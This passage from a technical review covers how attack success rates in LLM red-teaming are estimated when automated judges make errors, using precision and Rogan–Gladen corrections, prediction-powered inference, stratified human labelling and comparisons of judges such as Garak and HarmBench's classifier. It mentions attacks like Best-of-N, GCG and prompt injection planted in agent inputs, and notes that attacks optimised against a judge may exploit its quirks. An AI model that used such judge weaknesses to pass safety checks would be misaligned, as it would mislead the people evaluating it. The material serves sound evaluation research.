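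The judge's error rates in the formula must also be for the same unit as the reported success rate, whether that is a single attempt or a whole goal. False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, so if a goal counts as a success when at least one of K attempts succeeds, an auditor must either correct the individual verdicts first or measure the judge's errors on whole goals.

### Multiplying by precision

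A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), a single-author preprint from a company, recommends that papers publish the corrected rate beside the raw one. This correction requires people to read only the flagged responses, which are few when attacks rarely succeed.

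The precision correction gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and that the judge caught, or Se·α. In the example with a reported success rate of 1% and a specificity of 0.995, about half of the flagged responses are false alarms, so the corrected rate is 0.50%. The true rate is 0.72%, because the correction leaves out the 0.22% of attempts that succeeded but that the judge missed. Gao acknowledges this limit for language-model judges whose main error is missing harmful responses.

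Precision also depends on how common successful attacks are. The same judge has a precision of 50% when the true success rate is 0.72% and 94% when it is 10%. An auditor can't take the precision measured on a benchmark where attacks often succeed and apply it to a well-defended model.

Even this partial correction can reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the rates were multiplied by precision. That attack, Best-of-N, tries many variations of a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses, so the judge has many chances to raise a false alarm.

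### Uncertainty from the human-labelled sample

Auditors estimate sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample, so the confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + α²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of attempts that the judge scored, m₀ is the number of failed attacks in the labelled sample and m₁ is the number of successful ones. The first term is the ordinary sampling error in the reported rate. The other two come from the labelled sample.

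Suppose the judge flagged 10 of 1,000 attempts. In the labelled sample, it wrongly flagged one of 200 failed attacks and caught 70 of 100 successful ones. The corrected success rate is 0.72%. Treating the judge's error rates as known gives a margin of 0.9 percentage points either side. Including the uncertainty in those rates widens the margin to 1.7 points, so the interval runs from zero to about 2.4%. Even with unlimited judged attempts, the margin would be 1.4 points. These figures use a normal approximation, which is crude when the labelled sample contains only one false alarm. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version for small samples, which gives almost the same upper end here.

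The 200 failed attacks account for nearly all of the labelled sample's contribution, because a low α makes the last term tiny. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten responses of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. In this example, the variance is smallest when about 20 failed attacks are labelled for every successful one.

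Some developers may only want to show that the true rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into one on the judge's reported rate, then lowers the converted limit to allow for uncertainty in both samples. With the figures above and a limit of 1%, a model passes at 95% confidence only if the judge flags two or fewer of 1,000 attempts. But this judge would wrongly flag about five, so a model that never failed would pass only about one time in eight. With 10,000 attempts and 2,000 labelled failures, a model could pass with up to 87 flagged responses, well above the 50 or so expected for a model that never failed. These figures are only indicative, because Feng and colleagues warn that their approximation may lose precision when failures are rare.

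### Prediction-powered inference

An auditor can also correct the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average over all the attempts and adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts in a labelled sample:

α = (judge's average over all attempts) + (average of human verdict − judge verdict in the labelled sample).

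Suppose the judge flags 1% of 1,000 attempts. People score a random 300 of them and find four harmful responses. The judge flagged three in the same sample, so its rate was too low by 1 in 300, or 0.33 percentage points. Adding that to the original 1% gives a corrected rate of 1.33%. A bad judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and the method doesn't magnify the noise by dividing by J.

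In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen inversion unless the judge is perfect. They also showed that, in large samples with yes-or-no verdicts, no method does better than a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that gives less weight to a less informative judge. In a test on human preferences between chatbots, with a tenth of the comparisons labelled, the tuned version's 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. The inversion's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, covering most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

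Their simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, far above those of a well-defended model, but their variance formulas also apply to lower rates. The table shows the formulas' results for the running example, with a true rate of 0.72%, a sensitivity of 0.70, a specificity of 0.995 and unlimited judged attempts. A relative variance of 2 means that the method needs twice as many human labels as an estimate that ignores the judge, for the same precision.

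| Method | Relative variance | What the labelled sample and the audited responses must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | The true success rate |
| Rogan–Gladen inversion | 1.9 | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.996 | The average gap between human and judge verdicts |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.65 | The same gap, with the judge's verdicts at about half weight |

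With a randomly drawn labelled sample, the inversion is worse than using the human labels alone, and the basic form of prediction-powered inference is hardly better. Its tuned version saves about a third of the labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that human labels alone are sometimes the better choice. By their formula, if the true rate is 1%, the inversion beats human labels alone only if the judge is right on more than 99% of both successes and failures. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough for the inversion to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

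*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of human labels in advance. When the judge's verdicts carry no information, these formulas reduce to the standard sample-size formulas.

### When the labelled sample differs from the audited responses

The last column of the table matters most when the auditor borrows a labelled sample. Suppose half of the responses in the borrowed sample are harmful, which is roughly the share in the public set that Gao used. The judge in the running example would flag 35% of that sample, while people would flag 50%, so prediction-powered inference would add almost 15 percentage points to the audited model's 1%. The inversion would still give the correct 0.72%, because it uses only the judge's error rates, which are the same in both sets. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for using the inversion despite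 its higher variance.

The correction assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the response is harmful. But responses from another model, or to another kind of attack, may be harder to judge. If the judge's specificity is 0.995 on the labelled sample but 0.99 on the audited responses, the corrected success rate is 0.72% when the true rate is zero.

Fiedler, of the job site Indeed, shows how much this can distort a comparison between models. He had two judges mark the answers of two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12 or 13 points behind, depending on the judge. Inverting with one set of error rates for both models increased the gap to 22 or 33 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong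 ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With separate error rates for each model, the intervals no longer excluded zero but were too wide to use, such as −64 to +53 points. The tuned form of prediction-powered inference, with labels from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points.

On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between them, yet correcting both models' scores with shared error rates still produced a statistically significant gap of 6 or 9 points. Shared rates can therefore mislead even when a judge's error rates look similar for both models, so a developer who claims that a new version is safer than the old one needs human labels on responses from both.

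Reusing the labelled sample to tune or choose the judge can also bias the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that prediction-powered inference is valid only if the judge's verdicts are independent of the labelled data. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it agrees with the labelled responses, the judge will look more accurate on them than it is on other responses. Feng and colleagues likewise want a separate set of labels for choosing between judges.

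The simplest protection against all of these problems is to draw the labelled sample at random from the audited responses once the judge is final. If the attack search selected those responses by the judge's score, the judge may make unusual errors on them, but a random sample of them will reflect those errors.

### An audit of 1,000 attempts

When the auditor has the full log, the judge's verdicts can also decide which responses people read. The log contains two groups, the marked successes and the marked failures, and the true rate is

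α = p·a + (1 − p)·b,

where a is the share of marked successes that people confirm and b is the share of marked failures that they find harmful. The auditor can sample the two groups at different rates and estimate a and b separately. This suits red teaming, where the first group is often small enough to read completely.

Suppose a developer logged 1,000 attempts and the judge marked ten as successful. People read all ten and confirm them, then read a random 300 of the 990 marked failures and find nothing harmful. The best estimate of the true success rate in the log is still the developer's 1.0%. Multiplying by the judge's precision doesn't change the rate because the precision is 100%.

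The 690 unread responses may still contain some missed successes. If there were D among the 990, the chance that a random 300 would include none of them is

(690/990) × (689/989) × (688/988) × …,

with D factors in all. For eight missed successes this is 5.5%, and for nine it is 3.8%. Up to eight are therefore compatible with the clean reading at 95% confidence, so the log may contain 18 successes, a rate of 1.8%. In that case the judge caught only 56% of them. A single harmful response among the 300 would have raised the estimate to 1.3% and the upper limit to 2.3%.

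This limit holds only because the responses were drawn at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking a fixed set of model outputs, distinguishes what the labels establish by themselves from what random sampling adds. Without random sampling, the 310 labels establish only that the rate in the log is between 1%, if none of the unread responses is harmful, and 70%, if all of them are. If the developer had chosen the 300 responses to read, the rate could still be anywhere in that range.

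Reading all the marked successes also makes better use of the labels than sampling at random and ignoring the verdicts. A random sample of 310 entries from the whole log would include about three of the ten known successes. If people found just those three, the upper limit would be about 2.2%.

Reading more attempts lowers the limit slowly. The auditor would have to read about 450 without finding a missed success to reduce the possible missed successes from eight to four, and 941 to rule out even one. This limit covers only the logged attempts. To bound the model's success rate on further attempts of the same kind, the auditor also has to allow for chance variation in the 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, dividing the 5% error allowance equally between the two sources of error would give an upper limit of about 3.1%.

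The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every harmful response, but they may miss a larger share of them when harmful responses are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, call this tendency the prevalence effect. They studied it on a medical image-labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed the abnormality. Among the practice images that gave labellers feedback, they set its frequency to either 20% or 50%. They conclude that managers can reduce misses by adjusting that frequency, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating the answers afterwards.

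An auditor can measure how often the readers miss harmful responses by mixing known ones into the 300 without telling the readers which they are. If the readers catch only 80% of the known ones and find no others, there could still be about ten missed successes instead of eight, and the upper limit on the log's success rate rises to 2.0%.

### Sampling by judge score

Many judges give a score as well as a verdict, and the successes they miss may mostly score just below the cut-off. The auditor can then divide the responses marked as failures into groups, or strata, by score and read more of those with high scores.

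Now suppose that, in the same audit, ten of the 990 responses marked as failures are really harmful: nine among the 90 with the highest scores and one among the other 900. Estimating the number of missed successes from a random sample of 300 would give a standard error of 4.8. Reading all 90 high-scoring responses and a random 100 of the rest would reduce the standard error to 2.8, with only 190 responses to read.

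The auditor must weight each finding by the number of responses it represents. A harmful response among the 90 counts once, because people read that whole group, while one among the 100 counts nine times. If people find nine in the first group and none in the second, the weighted estimate is nine missed successes, which gives an estimated true rate of 1.9% for the log. Without weights, nine in 190 would suggest a rate of 4.7% among all the marked failures, giving an estimate of 47 missed successes and a true rate of 5.7%.

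*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to online platform content. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to be reviewed, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of review. The score is never used as a label, so it doesn't have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* makes the same point about models' reported confidence, which can be badly calibrated and still useful if it separates outputs with different error rates. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) found in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that using strata in prediction-powered inference can make confidence intervals substantially tighter, particularly where the judge's accuracy differs between strata.

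Auditors still need to read a random sample from every group, including the one with the lowest scores. If nobody reads those responses, no weighting can reveal an attack that the judge confidently missed. If an auditor reads 100 of the 900 low-scoring responses and finds no successes, up to about 25 missed successes could remain in that group at 95% confidence, compared with eight in the whole log after 300 random readings that find none. Scores can therefore reduce the number of labels needed for an estimate, but a low upper limit requires reading a large share of every group.

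## Experiments that score the same responses with different judges

Correcting a success rate requires human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper check is to re-score the developer's stored responses with a second automated judge, so that only the judging changes. Without human labels, this check can show that a reported rate depends on the choice of judge, but not which judge is right.

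### What disagreement implies about error

Suppose judges A and B score the same n responses. If b is the number that only A marks as successful and c is the number that only B does, the disagreement rate is

D = (b + c) / n,

and the gap between the two reported success rates is (b − c)/n. The gap can be zero even when the judges often disagree about successes. If A and B each flag 10 of 1,000 responses but have only five in common, both report a 1% success rate, yet each rejects half of the other's successes.

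When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong, provided that both judges are trying to apply the same criterion. When the verdicts match, either both are right or both are wrong. The two error rates therefore satisfy

e_A + e_B = D + 2S,

where S is the share of responses that both judges get wrong. Since S can't be negative, the error rates sum to at least D, and at least one judge is wrong on D/2 of the responses or more. In the example D is 1%, so at least one judge has an error rate of 0.5%. That sounds small, but it is half the reported success rate.

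Agreement between judges sets no upper limit on their error rate, because S can't be calculated from the verdicts alone. Two judges that never disagree could both be wrong half the time. In other tasks, language models share many of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three leading models from different providers. Each picked the better of two chatbot answers more than 90% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and their unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time.

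### Re-scoring the Garak scanner

The largest experiment so far that re-scored responses to attacks is in *When Scanners Lie*, a Fujitsu preprint by Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026). They studied Garak, a popular open-source tool that runs a library of attacks against a language model and reports a success rate for each category of attack. Most of Garak's judges are simple rules, such as a search for certain phrases. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against three models, then had another model, Grok 4.1, score the same responses using a general set of instructions.

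Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. In the category with 97% disagreement, at least one of the judges must have been wrong on at least 48% of the responses.

The experiment covered about 23,000 responses, but the researchers scanned each model three times with its randomness set to zero. The repeats should be nearly identical, which leaves about 7,700 distinct cases. The smaller sample hardly matters when judges disagree on half of the responses, but it would matter for a category close to the 5% line.

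To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues compared both with GPT-5.2 on the 22 categories. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time on average, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. Erez and colleagues report this as a rise in accuracy, but they measured accuracy mainly against another language model. The only human check was by the first author, who labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. With that sample size, the true agreement could be between about 89% and 96%. The sample had only about eight responses per category.

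If the reference is wrong 7% of the time and every mistake favours Grok, the comparison can be off by up to 14 percentage points. Grok would still be about three points ahead. If the reference is wrong 11% of the time, even Grok's lead is no longer certain.

Three categories account for over 60% of the improvement. Without them, the averages are 81% for Garak's judges and 88% for Grok. In one of the three, Garak's rule matched GPT-5.2 on only 2% of responses, so reversing its verdicts would have made them match almost every time. This suggests the rule was measuring something other than what GPT-5.2 counted as success, rather than making random errors. In four other categories, Garak's rules agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did. An auditor would therefore do better to check the judge for each category than to replace every judge.

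The paper also reports that a category's success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the judge. This worst case assumes that all the disagreements between Grok and GPT-5.2 in a category point in the same direction, whereas in practice some would cancel out.

### Why agreement looks high when successes are rare

If nearly all attacks fail, two judges will agree on nearly all responses even if they never agree on a success. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e, if each judge flagged its usual share of responses at random:

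κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the earlier example, where each judge flags 10 of 1,000 responses, with five in common, they agree on 99% of responses. They would agree on 0.01² + 0.99², or 98.02%, by chance, so kappa is only about 0.49. If they had no flagged responses in common, they would still agree on 98% of responses, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

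Two comparisons of judges had the same raw agreement, 92%, but very different kappas. In the first, covered below, two models judged 178 attacks, about half of which succeeded, and kappa was 0.84. The second, from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), compared OpenAI's moderation tool with one person's labels on 1,040 responses, and kappa was 0.21. The person labeled 48 responses as successes and the tool flagged 58, but only 13 responses were in both groups.

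Kappa depends on how often attacks succeed, so it can't be compared freely between tests. Two judges that make independent errors, each with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.995, have a kappa of 0.53 if half of all attacks succeed, 0.41 if 1% do and 0.09 if 0.1% do. A developer gives readers more information by publishing the four counts behind kappa: responses flagged by both judges, by only the first, by only the second and by neither.

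A high kappa doesn't rule out shared errors either. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering several countries, two judge models had a kappa of 0.84 with each other on 500 attack responses. For yes-or-no verdicts, that means they disagreed on at most about 8%. One disagreed with the human annotator on 20% of the responses and the other on 16%. By the formula for shared errors, both must have disagreed with the annotator on about 14% of responses, compared with 3% if those disagreements were independent. Some of these may be the annotator's mistakes, but comparing the two models alone would have revealed none of them.

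### Re-scoring a judge that also ran the attacks

A second judge is an obvious check when a single model has both written the attacks and scored them. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested AI agents that work with business software such as e-mail and calendars, where an attacker can plant instructions in the content an agent reads. The researchers work for StackOne, a software company, and the paper also presents their own defence against these attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated the attacks and judged the results. To see whether this had inflated the success rate, the researchers had GPT-5.4 re-score 178 stored attempts in which Haiku had also been the target.

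The judges could call an attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. Counting partial successes as harm gives these results:

| | GPT-5.4: harm | GPT-5.4: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: harm | 89 | 3 | 92 |
| Haiku: no harm | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 178 |

The judges agreed on 164 attempts (92.1%) and differed on 14. Changing the judge raised the harm rate from 52% to 56%, because the new judge flagged 11 of those 14 as harmful and the original judge flagged the other 3. McNemar's test uses only the 14 disagreements to check whether a shift like this could be due to chance. If neither judge tended to flag more than the other, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 5.7% of the time. The shift therefore narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

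The test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, because five that all go the same way still give a p-value of 6.25%. When attacks rarely succeed, even a large re-scoring may not produce that many. The test also detects only a shift in the rate. If A and B each flag five responses that the other does not, it detects no shift, however serious the disagreement.

The data are too weak to support Dingeto and Leeney's conclusion that Haiku's double role did not inflate the success rate. Their evidence is that GPT-5.4 found more harm than Haiku did. But the 178 attempts came from only 96 scenarios, so they are not independent, and the real p-value is probably higher than 5.7%. GPT-5.4 may also have a lower threshold for harm. It scored all 11 of the successes it added as partial. If only full successes count, Haiku found more than GPT-5.4 (65 versus 62), though that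 difference is well within chance.

Haiku's roles as attacker and target could also have biased its verdicts in opposite directions. It might rate its own attacks as too successful and its own responses as too safe, and the two biases could cancel out. To separate them, both judges would also have to score attempts with other attackers and other targets. If Haiku's verdicts were biased towards its own attacks, the gap between the judges would change when the attacker changed.

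Some re-scorings clearly show which judge is stricter. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) covers unsafe overconfidence in medical answers, not attacks. GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 3,534 responses and disagreed on a third of them. Only GPT-5.4 nano marked the response as unsafe in 1,147 of these cases, and only Sonnet did in 15. These counts don't establish which judge is closer to the truth.

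### Comparisons under a different judge

The medical study partly supports comparing results scored by the same judge, even though absolute rates depend on the judge. An instruction meant to make the models' answers safer reduced the unsafe rate under both judges. But on the same 1,200 pairs of responses, the reduction was 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge and 13.1 with Sonnet. The judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 points for one model and by less than five for another, so no single adjustment would make their results match.

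Small differences between models are much less reliable. Wan and colleagues applied eight common judges to the same responses from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For the weaker of two attacks, the success rate against Llama 3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. Six judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other. A seventh gave Llama 2 the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2. But all eight judges gave the stronger attack a much higher success rate than the weaker one, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

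Even a large gap between two models' attack success rates can reverse if the judges work in very different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

Rewording a judge's instructions can matter as much as replacing the judge model. In the single-author preprint *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to score six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changes in phrasing alone moved the rate by up to 20 points, and most of the variation did not depend on whether the prompt asked for a step-by-step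 assessment or gave the judge an expert persona.

The effect varied by model and by type of request. GPT-4.1's rate changed by only two points. Across all six models, the rate changed by 40 points for copyright requests and about four for chemical and biological ones. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was best. But it does show that an auditor needs both the exact prompt and the name of the judge model, and should check that neither changed between the two versions being compared.

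### When a disagreement is not an error

The lower bound on error applies only if the judges use the same criterion, and often they don't. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as a parody that did not fulfil the request. Each verdict is defensible under some definition of harm. Other disagreements came from clear mistakes, as when the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

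The cut-off can also create disagreement. One judge in the same experiment rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. An auditor therefore needs to set the criterion and the cut-off before treating the disagreement rate as a measure of error.

Conversely, judges can disagree often without affecting the success rate. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had three leading models score 112 responses from 15 conversations on a five-point scale. Pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time, but they mostly differed over whether a refusal was hard or soft, and the attack has failed in both cases. All three judges agreed on the four successful attacks, but four cases are too few to rely on. The true rate of unanimous agreement on successes could be as low as 47%. The researchers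 also counted an attack as successful only if at least two judges did, which excluded any success that just one judge recognised.

Responses on which judges disagree are also good candidates for human labeling. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, unanimously accepted 10 and split on the other 112. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 successes that the human reader found, so reading about a tenth of the responses would have found most of the successes. With only two judges, particularly two that make similar mistakes, the disputed group would be smaller and could include fewer of the successes. As with sampling by judge score, the auditor would still have to read some of the responses that every judge rejected.

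## Studies that check judges against human labels

Human labels can show which of two judges is right and how often both are wrong. Studies that collected such labels have found that judges are right between about 50% and 98% of the time. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose the responses for people to label.

### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and used five attack methods to test them on four open models of up to 32 billion parameters. People labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored as harmful. This produced 6,642 labels on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

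Only 1,437 of these responses, or 22%, were harmful. The paper swaps the percentages and reports 78% as harmful. But it also reports that each score on the scale was rarer than the one below it, which would be impossible if 78% had scored 3 or more.

The researchers then tested four common judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless did not help. AUROC, a standard measure, is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. One of the judges, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

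The judges also tended to fail on the same responses. Three of them were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. For some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected the errors.

With so many false alarms, a single flagged response is poor evidence that an attack has worked, which is why Best-of-N ranked so much lower after the correction for precision. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request. If each had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, 13 would be enough for 95% confidence that at least one was. But flagged responses to the same request are often similar, and the same calculation would treat ten copies of one false alarm as a 91% chance of a real success, so it is safer to read a few of them.

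### What a screened sample can show

Screening made the test much harder than scoring an ordinary set of responses. Suppose attacks produce 10,000 responses, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that any judge would recognise. StrongREJECT flags the other 1,000, and 220 of those are harmful. A second judge that guesses at random on the 1,000 will make about 500 mistakes, so it is right on about 95% of all responses. Yet it flags about 110 harmful responses and 390 harmless ones, and so reports a success rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. Its 50% accuracy on the screened responses is a better guide to the reliability of its reported success rates than its 95% accuracy overall.

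The study can't measure any judge's overall sensitivity, because nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. It also can't measure overall specificity, because the sample leaves out most of the easy refusals. The sample is also biased against judges that resemble StrongREJECT. A judge that makes the same false alarms as StrongREJECT will score worse than one that makes just as many false alarms on other responses.

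Some of the apparent errors may come from differing definitions. Labellers assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so they could count a response as harmful even if its code would not run or it gave only partial help with heavy caveats. A judge that looks for usable content would disagree with them.

Random labelling mistakes are a less likely explanation for the judges' scores. An outside service supplied 4,272 of the labels, and the researchers reviewed 90 of these and agreed with 95%. If 5% of all labels were wrong at random, about a fifth of the "harmful" labels would be mistaken, because harmless responses were much more common. A perfect judge would then score about 90% on the balanced set, far above what the four judges achieved.

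### Whether optimised attacks do more harm

Schwinn and colleagues also followed several attacks as they progressed. Neither the human ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently, and later responses were no easier to judge. The researchers suggest that attacks may be optimising for quirks of the judge instead of real harm.

Screening weakens this conclusion too. An attack might produce one flagged response per 100 attempts at the start and 50 per 100 at the end, with 22% of the flagged responses harmful at both stages. Its real success rate would have risen fiftyfold, but the average harmfulness of the labelled responses would not have changed. According to the paper's appendix, screening probably made the early responses look more harmful.

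The comparison between attacks that use a judge and attacks that don't is also unclear, because the paper describes PAIR as refining its prompts with feedback from a safety judge but lists it among the methods that use no such feedback. A cleaner comparison is between GCG and a version that uses a judge's scores to guide its search. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 for standard GCG and 0.48 for the judge-guided version. This fits the idea that optimising against a judge produces responses that are harder to score, but the result covers only one judge and one model.

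A later paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), largely followed the same procedure, with people labelling only the responses a judge had flagged. Correcting for the judge's precision lowered the success rates, particularly against a model with stronger defences. The optimised attack still clearly beat the simpler method it was built on, so the judge's false positives did not explain all of its gains.

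### The same classifier on different samples

Gao compared judges on 596 responses that three people had labelled for HarmBench. HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses, had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974. The other judges were three small general-purpose models instructed to do the same task. They were usually right when they flagged a response, but their sensitivity was only 0.06, 0.17 and 0.65.

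Based on these figures, about 270 of the responses were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The classifier would have given a rate of 53%, and the three general models would have given 3%, 8% and 36%.

The classifier was also one of the four judges in the Coin Flip study, and two other studies tested it on different samples:

| Study | Labelled responses | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the set built to validate this classifier | 90% |
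| Mu | 400 from five attacks, including refusals | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100, half of them harmful | 83% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged by StrongREJECT, half of them harmful, from plain requests to two models | 45% and 58% |

The classifier had an advantage in Gao's test because HarmBench's developers created those responses to validate it. In the Coin Flip study, it scored only responses that another judge had already flagged, and most of those flags were wrong before the researchers balanced the set. An accuracy of 90% therefore may not hold on a developer's own logs. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's set. At that rate, a model with a true attack success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 17%, although plain refusals should produce fewer false alarms.

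The poor sensitivity of Gao's general models is probably due more to their small size than to their being general-purpose judges. They had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran five published sets of judging instructions on one 27-billion-parameter model. On the 400 responses, all five scored at least 0.81 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, compared with 0.11 to 0.72 for Gao's three models. The two studies used different responses and instructions, so size may not explain the whole gap.

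Mu also used a harder set of 330 responses with no outright refusals. As in the Coin Flip sample, 22% were harmful, but the two best methods were right 95% and 93% of the time, so judges can do better than guessing on a sample without refusals. Unlike the Coin Flip responses, these all came from one model and were not selected using another judge's flags. But the papers that introduced this set and Mu's first set each also introduced one of the six methods, and a method and its data may share assumptions about what counts as success.

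Even on this set, a method with high accuracy could still give a poor estimate of the success rate. One method was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the responses it flagged were harmless.

A response's style can also affect a judge's accuracy. In *Know Thy Judge*, a 2025 study from the company Dynamo AI, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses as lists, news reports or stories. A person who relabelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. But when the responses read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones (18 of 50), up from 12% (6 of 50). Another judge, Llama Guard 3, instead wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones, 18% compared with 12%. Such shifts would distort a comparison between a model and a new version that writes differently. Eiras and colleagues, like Gao, also found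 that deliberate changes to a response can make some judges miss most or all of the harm.

Llama Guard's results vary as much as the HarmBench classifier's. It was near chance in the Coin Flip study, but *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that version 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five errors were false alarms. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several turns of conversation, Llama Guard agreed with people on 93% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B, with a kappa of 0.83. On responses from Qwen3 8B, agreement was 79% but kappa was only 0.12, because chance alone would have produced 76% agreement. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a similar judge, Qwen3Guard, marked many refusals as compliance but rarely marked compliance as refusal.

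### Newer and larger judges

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, checked its judge against 600 human labels. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three tests to count as a successful attack. The judge agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The miss rate was 33% in biology and 11% in cybersecurity.

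These misses could affect the leaderboard, which counts an attack as universal if it works on more than 75% of the goals in at least one area, such as biology. If the judge misses a third of successes in biology, an attack that worked on every biology goal would score 67% on average, usually missing the threshold unless its responses were unusually easy to recognise as successes.

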